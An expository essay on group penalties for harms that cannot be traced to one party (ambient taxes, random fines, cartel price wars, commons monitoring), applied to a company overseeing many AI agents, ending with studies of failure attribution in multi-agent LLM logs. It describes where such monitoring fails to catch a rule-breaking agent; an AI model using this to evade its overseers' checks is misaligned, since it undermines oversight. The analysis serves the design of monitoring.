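Fertiliser from many farms washes into the same river, and a regulator can measure the pollution in the water but not how much came from each farm. In 1988 the economist Kathleen Segerson proposed charging every farm for the total. Economists call this an *ambient tax*. Let $e_i$ be the pollution from farm $i$, $B_i(e_i)$ its profit before tax, and $t$ the damage that one more unit of pollution does. After tax, the farm earns

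$$B_i(e_i) - t\,(e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n)$$

Each extra unit of pollution from a farm raises that farm's bill by $t$, whatever the other farms do. The farm therefore cuts its pollution until cutting another unit would cost it more than $t$. It should stop there, because a further cut would cost more than the damage it prevented. Metering every farm and taxing each one $t$ per unit of its own pollution would give the same incentive.

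However, the ambient tax collects far more money. Individual taxes would raise $t$ times the total pollution, but under the ambient tax each of the $n$ farms pays that whole amount, so the regulator collects $n$ times as much. A unit of pollution has to cost its source $t$, and since the regulator does not know the source, it has to charge every farm $t$ for each unit. Holmstrom's theorem follows from the same reasoning, and the regulator corresponds to the outsider who takes the surplus.

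The regulator can return the money as a fixed payment to each farm, or charge only for pollution above a target. Segerson's version also subsidizes every farm when pollution is below the target. If all the farms make the right choice, none of them pays anything. But when one farm adds a unit above the target, the others still pay for it.

The company in the running example could charge each AI agent's owner $1 for every unit the day's total is above 1,000, and pay each owner $1 for every unit it is below. The violator's 10 extra units would cost its owner $10 a day and the other 99 owners a total of $990. Even without a violator, ordinary variation would move each owner's bill up or down by about $10 a day, compared with about $1 if each agent had a separate meter and the price were the same.

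Regulators have seldom tried ambient taxes. *Nonpoint Source Pollution When Polluters Might Cooperate* (Millock and Salanié, 2005) gives a close example from Florida's Everglades, where land taxes rise automatically if the area misses a target for reducing phosphorus. A regulator could also use the tax only as a threat. *Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson and Wu, 2003) models a policy that first gives farmers a chance to meet a target voluntarily. The regulator pays to study the farms, works out the right rate and imposes a permanent tax only if they miss the target. The threat is stronger if the tax would apply to pollution well below the target, because farmers, once taxed, would owe money even if they met it. But this also makes free riding more likely, since some farmers will do extra work to avoid the tax while their neighbours do nothing.

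### Six polluters in a laboratory

Spraggon (2007), in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments Under Differing Information Conditions*, tested Segerson's tax and subsidy on groups of six people over 25 rounds. Each participant chose a number that stood for pollution. In some groups everyone could choose up to 100, and a participant who chose $x$ earned

$$25 - 0.002\,(100 - x)^2$$

before tax. Everyone then paid 0.3 for each unit by which the group's total exceeded 150, or received 0.3 for each unit below. The best choice for each participant was 25, whatever the others did. In mixed groups, three large polluters could choose up to 125 and should have chosen 50, and three small ones could choose up to 75 and should have chosen zero.

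Without the tax, a group that maximised its earnings would have had a total of 600. With it, the average totals were between 151 and 175 in the identical groups and between 170 and 197 in the mixed ones. Spraggon measured efficiency as the share of the possible improvement over the untaxed outcome that the group achieved. It depended partly on what participants knew:

| Participants knew | Identical polluters | Large and small polluters |
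|---|---|---|
| Only their own payoffs | 89% | 80% |
| Their own payoffs and the group's size | 87% | 82% |
| Everyone's payoffs | 96% | 85% |

Each figure comes from only three groups, and the groups with full information were at a different university. The differences between rows are therefore less certain than the overall result that the tax greatly reduced pollution.

The tax worked less well for individuals. The large polluters cut too much and the small ones too little. If everybody had chosen correctly, both types would have earned the same, but with full information the small polluters earned 13.91 Canadian dollars on average and the large ones 7.29. When participants in mixed groups knew only their own payoffs, four of the nine large polluters had gone bankrupt by the last round. A participant in those groups who made the right choice every time would have earned 13.75 a round before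 tax and, at the average group total of 197, paid about 14 in tax. An earlier experiment, in Spraggon (1998), *Exogenous Targeting Instruments as a Solution to Group Moral Hazards*, likewise found that people who chose correctly could run up "hefty fines".

Other laboratory results disagree about which scheme works best, so a regulator could not safely choose one on theory alone. In Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas (2005), *Efficiency of nonpoint source pollution instruments*, where pollution also harmed the polluters, a plain ambient tax was very efficient and reliable, and a group fine was fairly good, but a combined tax and subsidy left people worse off than no regulation. *Collective and Random Fining versus Tax/Subsidy* reports nearly the opposite. Participants chose the efficient action more often under a tax and subsidy than under fines, and under fines they cleaned up even less once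 they had experience.

### When polluters can talk

Polluters who can coordinate can exploit the subsidy. In Spraggon's identical groups, six participants who each chose 25 would earn 13.75 apiece. If they all agreed to choose zero, each would earn 5 plus a subsidy of 45. The regulator would pay a total of 270 to prevent damage worth 45.

A plain ambient tax also becomes too strong when polluters decide together. Someone deciding alone counts only their own 0.3 per unit, but a group of six counts all six bills, or 1.8. Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2008), in *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*, found that emissions were close to the efficient level when participants could not communicate and considerably below it when they could. They showed that scaling down the tax could correct this. Dividing it by the number of polluters also makes each bill much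 smaller. *Nonpoint source pollution*, a later experiment on this reduced tax, found that polluters cut their emissions when they could talk for free.

A regulator who divides the tax by $n$ needs to know that the group cooperates. With Spraggon's numbers, the reduced rate is 0.05. Six people acting separately under that rate would each choose 87.5, and pollution would be three and a half times the target.

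It does not help to offer groups a choice of ambient tax rates. Millock and Salanié show that cooperative groups cope better with high rates, so any such menu leaves them with a rate at least as high as everyone else's, when they need a lower one. Their solution is to offer a choice between the reduced ambient tax and individual meters with the full tax. If both taxes apply from the first unit, the payoffs per person in Spraggon's example are:

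| | Reduced ambient tax | Individual meters |
|---|---|---|
| Group that cooperates | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Group that does not | −1.56 | 6.25 |

A group of polluters that doesn't cooperate will choose to be metered, while a group that does is indifferent between meters and the ambient tax. A small discount on the tax would therefore persuade the cooperating group to accept it, and the regulator would save the cost of metering that group. The scheme assumes that the polluters know how well they cooperate and that the regulator could meter them if necessary.

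### Punishing members at random

Holmstrom's theorem assumes that people care only about their average pay. If members dislike risk, a team can keep all its money and still deter shirking by threatening to hold a lottery when output is low. Rasmusen compares two kinds of lottery. In a *scapegoat* contract, the others split one randomly chosen member's money. In a *massacre* contract, one randomly chosen member gets all the money.

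Neither lottery deters a partner who doesn't mind risk. If one of the ten partners does no work, the team produces $5,400. The members keep all of it, so each receives $540 on average under either lottery. The shirker gives up $60 of expected pay and saves $300 of effort.

Now suppose each member dislikes risk equally at any level of wealth and values a coin toss for $1,000 at only $380. In a slightly simplified version of Rasmusen's model, which treats effort as a cost in money, a member who works ten hours ends up with $300 after subtracting that cost. A member who does no work under the massacre contract has a 10% chance of $5,400 and a 90% chance of nothing. Someone this cautious values that gamble at only about $105, so working is clearly better.

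The scapegoat contract is too mild to deter the same person from shirking. If they do no work, they have a 90% chance of $600 and a 10% chance of nothing, which is worth about $520 to them. The team could make the contract work by having the scapegoat also pay the others a fine of about $1,200. Rasmusen proves that if any contract that keeps all the money in the team can achieve efficient effort, the massacre contract can, because it exposes a shirker to the greatest possible risk.

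Rasmusen's proof assumes that output depends only on effort, in which case nobody shirks and the lottery never takes place. If bad luck could also reduce output, the massacre contract would regularly ruin nine honest members out of ten, and Rasmusen accepts that its advantage might disappear. He also suggests that a team with rough information about individual effort could use it to choose whom to punish, making the shirker somewhat more likely to be chosen than the others. A noisy test of individual agents could provide this information, although it would often pick out someone innocent.

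In 1991, Anastasios Xepapadeas proposed fining polluters at random and giving the money to those who escaped the fine. Critics pointed out that this contradicted Holmstrom's theorem, because Xepapadeas had assumed that polluters did not mind risk. Alpízar, Requate and Schram (2004), in *Collective versus Random Fining*, therefore tested a version in which nobody received the money. They recruited 16 pairs of managers from Costa Rican coffee mills, which pollute shared rivers, and 37 pairs of students. Each member of a pair could clean up zero to three units of pollution, and the efficient choice was two each. If the pair cleaned up fewer than four units in total, either both members paid a fine or one, chosen at random, paid it.

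The researchers found no significant difference between collective and random fines after allowing for the order in which participants played the two games. Depending on the round, 33% to 68% of pairs made choices from which neither player could gain by deviating alone. Losses under the collective fine could be uneven. When both players cleaned up two units, each earned 74. If one cleaned up only one unit, that player's earnings fell to 72 and the honest partner's fell to 32, because both paid the same fine but the honest partner had also paid for the full clean-up.

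### Price wars without cheats

When chance affects the total, a group will sometimes be punished even if the penalty deters everyone from breaking the rules. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed this in a cartel, a group of firms that keep prices high by limiting production. Each firm is tempted to produce more than its share. The firms can see the market price but not one another's output, and the price falls both when a firm overproduces and when customers happen to buy less.

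In Green and Porter's model, the firms agree on a *trigger price*. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all abandon their output limits and compete normally for a fixed period, which lowers everyone's profits, and then they restrict output again. A firm that overproduces earns more in the short term but makes a price war more likely.

In one of their examples, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, and a price war lasts ten weeks. The cartel therefore holds for 40 weeks on average between price wars. Suppose each firm earns $100,000 a week while the cartel holds and $60,000 a week during a price war. Over a whole cycle, an honest firm averages $92,000 a week. Suppose also that cheating earns a firm an extra $7,000 in each normal week but doubles the weekly chance of a price war to 5%. Normal periods then last only 20 weeks on average, and the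 cheating firm averages about $91,300 a week, which is less than it would earn by being honest, so no firm cheats.

The price wars still happen about once a year, and each one punishes firms that kept to the agreement. The firms know this, because each can work out that the others had no reason to cheat. They start price wars anyway, because a cheat could earn $107,000 every week if they ignored low prices. A single firm also can't gain by holding back during a price war while the others compete.

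The trigger price is a detection test with a false positive rate of 2.5% a week. The penalty deters all cheating, so every alarm is false. Regular group penalties therefore don't show that anyone is breaking the rule or that the scheme has failed. Green and Porter make the same point about markets, where economists had often taken repeated price wars as a sign that a cartel was collapsing. They suggest that American railways in the 1880s ran a cartel of this kind, and the figures in their example are close to Porter's estimates for it.

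### Fairness and mutual monitoring

An ambient tax gives each farm the right incentive without identifying who was responsible for the pollution. A farm's bill depends partly on other farms, but it always falls by $t$ when the farm itself pollutes one unit less. By contrast, convicting people on group statistics can leave them with no reason to obey.

The remaining objection is that innocent people are charged or punished for what others did. *On the Acceptability of the Ambient Tax Mechanism* points out that this may make ambient taxes hard to accept, particularly for people who have taken costly steps to reduce their own pollution. One reply is that the tax is a price, not a punishment, so charging it doesn't imply that anyone did wrong. This is reasonable if the members agreed to the scheme beforehand, can leave it, and get the money back when everyone complies. It is much less convincing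 for the large polluters in Spraggon's experiment, some of whom went bankrupt after cutting more than they needed to. Rasmusen concedes that random punishments may seem "morally distressing", although he notes that people accept tournaments in which luck partly decides who loses.

Defenders of group penalties also argue that such penalties give members a reason to watch one another. Neighbours often know things that a regulator cannot find out. Millock and Salanié describe the Ankleshwar estate in Gujarat, India, where more than 400 chemical plants share a site. An outside agency might measure only the pollution leaving the estate, but the firms can inspect one another more easily. To protect the estate's reputation, their association has used information, small charges and fines to press members to clean up.

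The case makes the argument plausible, but the firms were protecting a shared reputation, so it doesn't show that a tax on the total would have had the same effect. Mutual monitoring also requires that members can see what others do and can penalize them, for example by excluding them from a cooperative. AI assistants that share a service anonymously can do neither, and group penalties tend to fail in large populations anyway. Where members can monitor one another, they take on the work of detection and may make false accusations of their own. They may also cooperate against the regulator, as the six polluters could by agreeing to collect the subsidy.

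A threat to punish a whole group may not be credible, because many people dislike punishing the innocent. The Geneva Convention forbids punishing people for offences they did not personally commit, and in a large experiment cited by Li and Schnedler (2024), most participants preferred to let the guilty go rather than punish the innocent. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, Li and Schnedler's paper, models a manager with this dislike. Any team member can take charge of a project and get the others to help. If nobody does and the project fails, the manager can't tell who should have taken charge and so blames no one. The members foresee this, and nobody takes charge.

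Li and Schnedler's solution is to name one member beforehand as the leader responsible for the project and protect everyone else from blame. Only the leader then has a reason to organise the work, so if the project fails, the manager knows who is at fault and can punish that person with a clear conscience. Protecting the others is essential because naming a leader would change nothing if the manager could still blame anyone. The leader must also be able to get the others to contribute. And if projects sometimes fail by chance, the manager has to accept occasionally blaming a leader who did everything right.

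## Monitoring in real commons and random individual checks

Communities that have shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for centuries mostly punish individual offenders, not the whole group. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) compares several such cases, including mountain pastures in the Swiss village of Törbel, common land in three Japanese villages, and irrigation systems in eastern Spain and the Philippines. People there seldom had to infer from the state of the resource who had broken a rule, because their arrangements made each person's conduct easy to see.

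### Turns, guards and fines

Along some canals near Valencia, farmers take water in a fixed order. A farmer whose turn is ending would like to keep the water a little longer, and the next farmer, waiting nearby, would like to start early. Each one's presence deters the other, and neither has to make a special trip to keep watch. The canal's water level would show only that somebody had taken too much. But the rotation allows only one farmer to take water at a time, so anyone whose gate is open out of turn is breaking the rule.

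*Successfully Governing the Commons* (Trawick, 2001) describes a village in the Peruvian Andes that shares scarce water with little conflict. Trawick argues that villagers have a strong incentive to obey the rules because the arrangements are fair and transparent.

Other communities rely on guards. In some Japanese villages, mounted patrols looked for people using the commons without permission and could demand cash and sake from those they caught. In Törbel, a 1517 rule let each family send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it could feed over the winter. Cows are easy to count, and the official who fined offenders kept half the money, which gave him a reason to enforce the rule.

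Figures on detection are rare. Records from 1443 in Castellón, another Spanish irrigation community, list about 200 illegal takings of water. Ostrom assumed that 1,000 farmers each irrigated 25 times a year, which gives roughly 25,000 opportunities to steal and a recorded rate of 0.8%. If guards and neighbours noticed only one theft in five, the true rate was 4%.

Ostrom also found that lasting commons tend to use graduated sanctions. A small first fine does less harm if the accusation is mistaken, and the offender still learns that others are watching. The Economic History Society's *Water Theft As Social Insurance* summarises research on trials of farmers in Mula, in southeastern Spain, between 1851 and 1948. Fines there were small and offence rates were low, and repeat offenders were treated more harshly. The researchers argue that tolerating some thefts can make a community better off,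 because a light penalty acts as insurance for a farmer who urgently needs water.

Ostrom chose these communities because they had lasted, so her cases cannot show how often similar rules failed elsewhere. Peris-Albentosa (2015), in *Las huertas valencianas*, argues that the standard accounts of Valencia's irrigation, including Ostrom's, need updating. Graduated penalties may also matter less than Ostrom suggested. Records covering several centuries show that self-governing commoners used relatively few sanctions and kept graduated ones mainly for immediate threats to the resource.

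Larger comparisons give some evidence that monitoring matters. In 2005 Clark Gibson, John Williams and Ostrom reported on 178 groups of forest users. Groups that regularly monitored and enforced their rules tended to have forests in better condition, whether or not their members were close-knit or formally organised. Cause and effect could partly run the other way, because people may be more willing to guard a forest that is in good condition.

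### Why not judge by the resource?

*The role of decentralized punishment*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, explains why communities would want to avoid inferring violations from the state of the resource. A fall in the catch may come from overfishing, destructive gear or a change in ocean currents. Missing water may have leaked away. When trees disappear from a forest that is hard to close off, community members may be unable to tell whether a member or an outsider cut them down.

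Punishing everyone after a bad result can still work, but it also hurts people who followed the rules. In one of FAO's examples, five people look after a shared resource such as a canal. More effort makes damage rarer, and every member loses 1 each time damage occurs. Nobody can see how hard the others work. Without a threat of punishment, each makes half the ideal effort and loses about 3.9 per period from damage and effort combined. If all made the ideal effort, each would lose 2. They can sustain that effort by threatening that everyone will stop work after damage occurs. But as with the cartel's price wars, they sometimes carry out the threat when nobody has cheated, so even the best such scheme leaves each of them losing about 2.5. FAO suggests that this is why people usually prefer other ways of deterring offenders.

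### How much a signal can reveal about each agent

David Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but that a thousand people could not. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026, forthcoming in *Theoretical Economics*) shows how a group's ability to cooperate depends on its size, the patience of its members and what they can observe.

They assume *individual-level noise*, meaning that chance affects each agent's result separately. For example, an agent may intend to use 10 units but end up using 12, whatever happens to the others. The signal depends only on these results, not directly on what the agents intended.

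The *channel capacity* $C$ of the aggregate signal is the most information it can give about all the individual results together. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A gauge that can show 16 levels therefore has a capacity of at most four bits, whether it measures the effect of ten agents or ten million.

This limit can also apply to a market price or a pollution level. Either can take any value, but random disturbances make nearby values impossible to tell apart. If the range of possible readings and the size of the disturbances stay the same as the group grows, the number of distinguishable readings also stays the same, so the capacity is bounded.

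An exact total provides slightly more information. If each of $N$ agents either overuses a server or does not, the number that overuse it has $N+1$ possible values, so the capacity is at most 6.7 bits for 100 agents and 13.3 bits for 10,000. The capacity per agent falls from 0.067 bits to 0.0013. Separate meters could provide up to one bit per agent in a group of any size. Ratings on eBay and Airbnb similarly provide more information as the number of users grows, because each user has a separate rating.

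Sugaya and Wolitzky's first result is that cooperation is impossible when

$$\frac{(1-\delta)\,N}{C}$$

is large. Here $1-\delta$ is the *discount rate*, the share by which agents value a benefit less if they have to wait one more period for it. Patient agents have a low discount rate. The proof combines three facts:

- Future rewards and penalties can influence an agent only as far as its choice changes the signal.
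- With individual-level noise, an agent's choice can change the signal only as far as the signal contains information about that agent's result.
- Because the results are independent, the information about all the agents adds up to at most $C$, which leaves an average of $C/N$ for each.

The theorem also gives an explicit limit. Let $\bar u$ be the difference between an agent's best and worst payoffs in one period, and let $\eta$ be the smallest probability that chance gives to any individual result. In any equilibrium (a situation in which no agent can gain by changing its strategy), the amount that an average agent gives up per period by not simply doing what pays best at once is at most

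$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-2\eta)}{\eta}\;\bar u\;\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{C}{N}}$$

where $C$ is in natural units, so that one bit counts as 0.693.

Suppose each agent decides every day whether to hold back from using a server heavily. Holding back costs it $0.50, and every agent earns $1 times the share of agents that hold back. On a quarter of days, chance makes an agent's measured use the opposite of what it decided. The discount rate is 1% a day. With 100 agents and a signal that shows only whether the total was too high, the formula gives about $3.50. That is far more than the $0.50 cost of holding back, so the theorem does not rule out full cooperation. With 10,000 agents, the formula gives $0.35, so on average agents can hold back at most 70% of the time.

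| Agents | Most they can hold back, yes-or-no signal | Most they can hold back, exact total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | No limit | No limit |
| 10,000 | 70% | No limit |
| 1,000,000 | 7% | 31% |

These are ceilings, and actual cooperation could be much lower. "No limit" means only that this theorem leaves full cooperation open.

### Checking a few agents at random

A *random individual check* is a full inspection of a few agents drawn by lot, while the rest go unobserved. In the 2023 version of their paper, Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that if $M$ of the $N$ agents undergo such a check each period, and everyone sees the results, cooperation is possible when

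$$\frac{(1-\delta)\,N\ln N}{M}$$

is small. They assume that chance does not blur the agents' own results too badly.

The capacity of these checks is proportional to $M$, so the conditions for success and failure differ only by the factor $\ln N$, which is 4.6 for 100 agents and 9.2 for 10,000. No other signal with the same capacity could do much better in a large group. For a given discount rate, checking 5 of 100 agents a day gives the same value as checking 1,000 of 10,000. The share of agents checked only doubles, from 5% to 10%, even though the number of checks grows 200-fold.

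The $N/M$ part of the condition comes from deterrence. An agent that faces a check on one day in 20 must lose at least 20 times its daily gain from cheating when a check exposes it. The factor $\ln N$ arises because chance affects individual results. An honest agent sometimes has a run of bad results, and its accumulated penalties can become so large that no further penalty is credible. The whole group may then have to stop cooperating for a while. A larger group is more likely to include such an agent, so everyone must be a little more patient or the checks a little more frequent.

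The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but does not guarantee it, since the same conditions also allow everyone to cheat forever. It also does not give a practical number of checks, because it does not specify a value for "small".

### Why punishing everyone fails in large groups

Sugaya and Wolitzky's result on group sanctions is much more pessimistic. If every penalty and reward moves all the agents' payoffs together, as in a price war, cooperation fails unless the agents' patience, measured by $1/(1-\delta)$, grows almost exponentially with the size of the group. Better monitoring does not help, because even if everyone could see every individual result, the group would use that information only to decide whether to punish everyone or no one.

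The running example shows why. Suppose the company punishes all its agents whenever the day's total passes the threshold with a 5% false positive rate. Among 100 agents, a violator taking 10 extra units raises the chance of punishment from 5% to 26%. A penalty of 48 units is then enough to cancel the gain, and each honest agent loses an average of 2.4 units a day to false alarms. Among 10,000 agents, the same violation raises the chance only to 6.1%, so the penalty has to be about 895 units. Each honest agent then loses an average of 45 units a day to false alarms, more than four times what it uses.

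A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer, but it also makes one violator less likely to push the total over it. To reduce the average loss from false alarms to 10 units a day for each of 10,000 agents, the company would have to set the threshold so high that it punished an honest group only about once in 250 billion days. The penalty for each agent would then have to be 2.5 trillion units, which is what an agent uses in almost 700 million years.

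Random checks avoid this problem because one day's reading from an agent's own meter is almost always enough to tell a violator from an honest agent.

| Units needed to deter one violator | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for everyone after a high total | 48 | 895 |
| Daily cost of false alarms to each honest agent | 2.4 | 45 |
| Penalty for the violator, 5 random checks a day | 200 | 20,000 |
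| Penalty for the violator, 5% of agents checked daily | 200 | 200 |

The theorem covers groups whose members can punish rule-breaking only by withholding their own future cooperation. An ambient tax differs because an outside regulator can charge every agent in proportion to the total.

Large organisations tend to single out offenders. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a legal maple syrup cartel in Quebec that monitors the sales of each of its more than 7,000 producers. Those who break its rules can face searches, fines and eventually the loss of their farms. Sugaya and Wolitzky doubt that members comply for fear of a general price war.

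### When one bit is enough

Without individual-level noise, one yes-or-no signal can support cooperation in a group of any size. Suppose the signal shows whether any agent failed to hold back, and a single failure ends cooperation permanently. Every agent then knows that its own failure would end cooperation. With the payoffs in the server example, all agents would hold back if the discount rate were 50% a day or less, regardless of their number.

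A small amount of noise ruins this arrangement in a large group. If each agent fails by accident on 1% of days, 100 agents all succeed on about 37% of days. For 10,000 agents, the chance that all succeed on a given day is less than one in $10^{43}$. The signal would indicate a failure almost every day, whatever any one agent did.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's limit also depends on how independent the noise is across agents. If agents fall into groups of $K$ that share the same random influences, the limit applies with $KC$ in place of $C$, which makes it weaker. If one influence can affect every agent's results at once, the limit no longer depends on the number of agents.

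Finally, their limit applies to the average agent, so a few agents may resist a strong temptation even when the signal contains little information. If one seller serves thousands of buyers and only the seller has a reason to cheat, watching the seller is enough. Likewise, if most of a company's AI agents have nothing to gain from breaking a rule, the company could concentrate its checks on the few that have something to gain.

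### Punishing on unreliable reports

Reports about individuals help only if they are accurate enough. Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni tested what people do when the reports may be wrong in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010). They put 192 participants in Bonn into groups of four for ten rounds. In each round, each participant received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot paid each member 0.4 tokens, so contributing a token benefited the group but left the contributor worse off than keeping it.

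Members then saw a report of what each of the others had given. Each report was right 100%, 90% or 50% of the time, depending on the group, and otherwise showed a random wrong number. In most groups, members could then pay one token to take three from another member.

With 50% accuracy, a quarter of the reports on a person who always gave all 20 tokens would show fewer than ten. The three other members received separate reports, so there was a 58% chance in each round that at least one of them saw such a false report.

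The researchers expected people to punish less when they were less sure. Instead, they punished more often, though a little more mildly each time:

| Accuracy of reports | Punishment available | How often members punished one another | Average contribution | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 12.8% | 16.8 | 56% |
| 90% | Yes | 17.5% | 16.4 | Not stated |
| 50% | Yes | 25.2% | 11.3 | 10% |
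| 50% | No | – | 8.8 | 44% |

When reports were unreliable, people were clearly worse off if they could punish than if they could not, and this did not improve with experience. In the last five rounds, groups whose reports were 50% accurate achieved 8% of the possible gains with punishment and 34% without it.

Wrongful punishment also discouraged cooperators. Members who had given less than average gave more after being punished, but those who had given at least the average gave less. Grechenig and colleagues found no sign that contributors allowed for the possibility that the punisher had seen a false report. They conclude that where information is poor, it may be best to rule out sanctions, for example by requiring a high standard of proof.

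The damage came partly from not knowing which reports were true. If the screen had shown only the correct half of the reports and left the rest blank, members would have seen the results of random individual checks. They would have known at least as much about what others really gave, and nobody would have lost tokens because of a false report.

Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, tested whether harsher punishment and more time would solve the problem. Their 339 participants in Sydney played in groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, a participant either kept 20 tokens or contributed them all, which paid every group member 10 tokens. In half the treatments, a contribution had a 10% chance of appearing in the public record as no contribution. A failure to contribute always appeared correctly.

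Ambrus and Greiner compared groups without punishment, groups in which one token took away three, and groups in which one token took away six with no upper limit. These are the average earnings per round after the cost of punishment:

| Public record | No punishment | Regular punishment | Strong punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 22.8 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Sometimes wrong | 22.0 | 19.1 | 23.5 |

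With a perfect record, earnings were higher when punishment was stronger. With a flawed record, earnings fell from 22.0 to 19.1 tokens under regular punishment, below the 20 tokens people would have had if nobody had ever contributed or punished. This drop was not significant in a simple comparison of groups, but a regression using all the treatments supported it. Strong punishment raised contributions from 4.0 to 16.0 tokens, but the harm it did offset most of the benefit.

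The base-rate problem also gets worse as cooperation improves. When punishment was strong and the record was flawed, people contributed about 80% of the time, so about 29% of the records showing no contribution were wrong. If everybody contributed, every such record would be wrong, and a group of three would still see at least one in 27% of rounds. A monitor that has made violations rare should therefore be more reluctant to punish on the same evidence.

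Groups can limit the damage by deciding on punishment together. *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019) reports a later experiment in which voting on punishment raised both cooperation and earnings, even when monitoring was imperfect. Voting helped mainly by reducing the punishment of people who had contributed.

Voting could also filter out mistakes if members had separate sources of information. In the Bonn experiment with 50% accuracy, there was a 58% chance that at least one of the three other members saw a full contributor as giving less than half, but only about a 16% chance that at least two did. Voting cannot correct an error in a public record, because every member sees the same error.

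## How well failures are attributed when AI agents' actions are logged

Participants in the Bonn punishment experiment had to act on unreliable reports about one another. A company that runs AI agents can often get much better information, because it can log every message and action. But the log may still not show whose action caused a bad result.

In studies of *failure attribution*, a team of language-model agents fails a shared task, such as answering a question from web pages. A person or another language model then reads the log and names the responsible agent and the *decisive step*, which most researchers define as the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. Failure attribution covers any agent whose action caused the failure, whether or not that agent broke a rule.

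*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A user asked a team of agents to estimate the earnings from collecting bottles, using information from Wikipedia. One agent, the recycling expert, tried several times to find the price per bottle and failed. Another, the validation expert, then assumed a price. It later said that somebody should check Wikipedia again, but the team kept the assumed price and gave a wrong answer. Xia and colleagues identify the validation expert's assumption as the decisive step, though one could also blame the recycling expert for not finding the price.

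### Naming the agent and naming the step

The first benchmark for attributing failures from agents' logs, Who&When, appeared in 2025 with 184 failed runs. Runs from automatically assembled teams averaged nine steps, and those from a hand-designed team averaged 29. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites, for comparison, early results in which a language model named the right agent in 51% to 54% of runs and the right step in about 13%.

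Newer models do better, especially at naming the agent. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, found that Anthropic's Opus 5 named the right agent in 23 of the hand-designed team's 28 runs (82%) but the right step in only 10 (36%). With so few runs, small differences between models on this benchmark mean little.

The agent is easier to name partly because there are fewer agents than steps. In a team of four that takes 29 steps, a random guess has a 25% chance of naming the right agent and a 3% chance of naming the right step. A model can also name the right agent but the wrong step, because each agent acts many times.

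Xia and colleagues built AgentLocate to improve on a single reading of the log. One model proposes which agent and step caused the failure, and three evaluators with different instructions review the log and give their own answers. The system combines these answers in a vote weighted by each evaluator's stated confidence, then uses the results to train the first model further. With a small open model, this raised accuracy on the automatic teams' runs from 31% to 69% for the agent and from 19% to 38% for the step. The agents that models most often misjudged included those that retrieve or verify information late in a run. Earlier mistakes often first become visible in these agents' steps, so a model can easily blame the wrong agent.

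Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, tackle this by separating agents that introduce an error from agents that pass one on. In one of their examples, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and later agents repeated the mistake. BLADE works in three stages:

1. It estimates which earlier steps each step relied on.
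2. For the most likely of these links, it checks whether the receiving agent used the information correctly, introduced an error, or passed on or repaired an existing one.
3. It gives these findings and the whole log to a model, which may choose any step as the decisive one.

Across five sets totaling 1,228 runs, BLADE averaged 67% accuracy at identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 58% at identifying the step. The same model averaged 60% and 52% when it read each log once, without the extra findings. Knowing which steps relied on which helped only inconsistently. Checking how agents used the information added another 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points to step accuracy on all four sets where Guo and colleagues tested it separately.

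### What the log leaves out

The logs in the Who&When benchmark contain what each agent wrote but not everything it was shown. If an agent gives a wrong figure, a reader may be unable to tell whether it misread a correct source or received a wrong one. Chen and colleagues estimate that the missing inputs make reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the benchmark's cases.

They therefore collected 220 failed runs from three systems with complete logs, including each agent's instructions and inputs. They also kept the systems working so that a model investigating a failure could rerun part of the task to test a suspected cause.

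| What the investigating model had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete log | 66% | 30% |
| Complete log and the ability to rerun steps | 67% | 33% |

The complete log helped considerably, but the model still named the wrong step in about two thirds of runs. The model also had the correct answer to the original task, which a monitor may not have. Without that answer, its accuracy with the complete log fell to 59% at naming the agent and 26% at naming the step.

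Early mistakes can be especially hard to find. In the hand-designed system, the model located 52% of decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan or a badly assigned subtask may cause no visible trouble until much later.

### Why experts disagree

All these scores depend on people having identified the right step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a benchmark called MP-Bench. Three experts independently read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had led to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16%, two marked 28%, and a single expert marked the other 56%.

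Experts disagree about which step was the mistake partly because they have different ideas of how the team should have worked. Someone who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will blame an early decision to write code, while someone who accepts that decision will look for a later error.

Experts may also follow different rules for assigning blame. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier misses the error, Chen and colleagues blame the verifier, because the team could still have recovered until then. Another expert might blame the agent that invented the fact. Some failures have no decisive action because an agent left something undone. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) labels these with the point at which the agent gave up.

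A benchmark with one "correct" step per run hides this disagreement among experts. If half the experts would choose step 4 and half step 9, and the benchmark records step 4, a model that picks step 9 scores zero on that run. An evaluation by In and colleagues instead ranks steps by how many experts marked them and compares this with a model's own ranking over several attempts. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on automatic teams' runs and 0.44 on the hand-designed team's longer runs. Random rankings scored 0.31 and 0.13.

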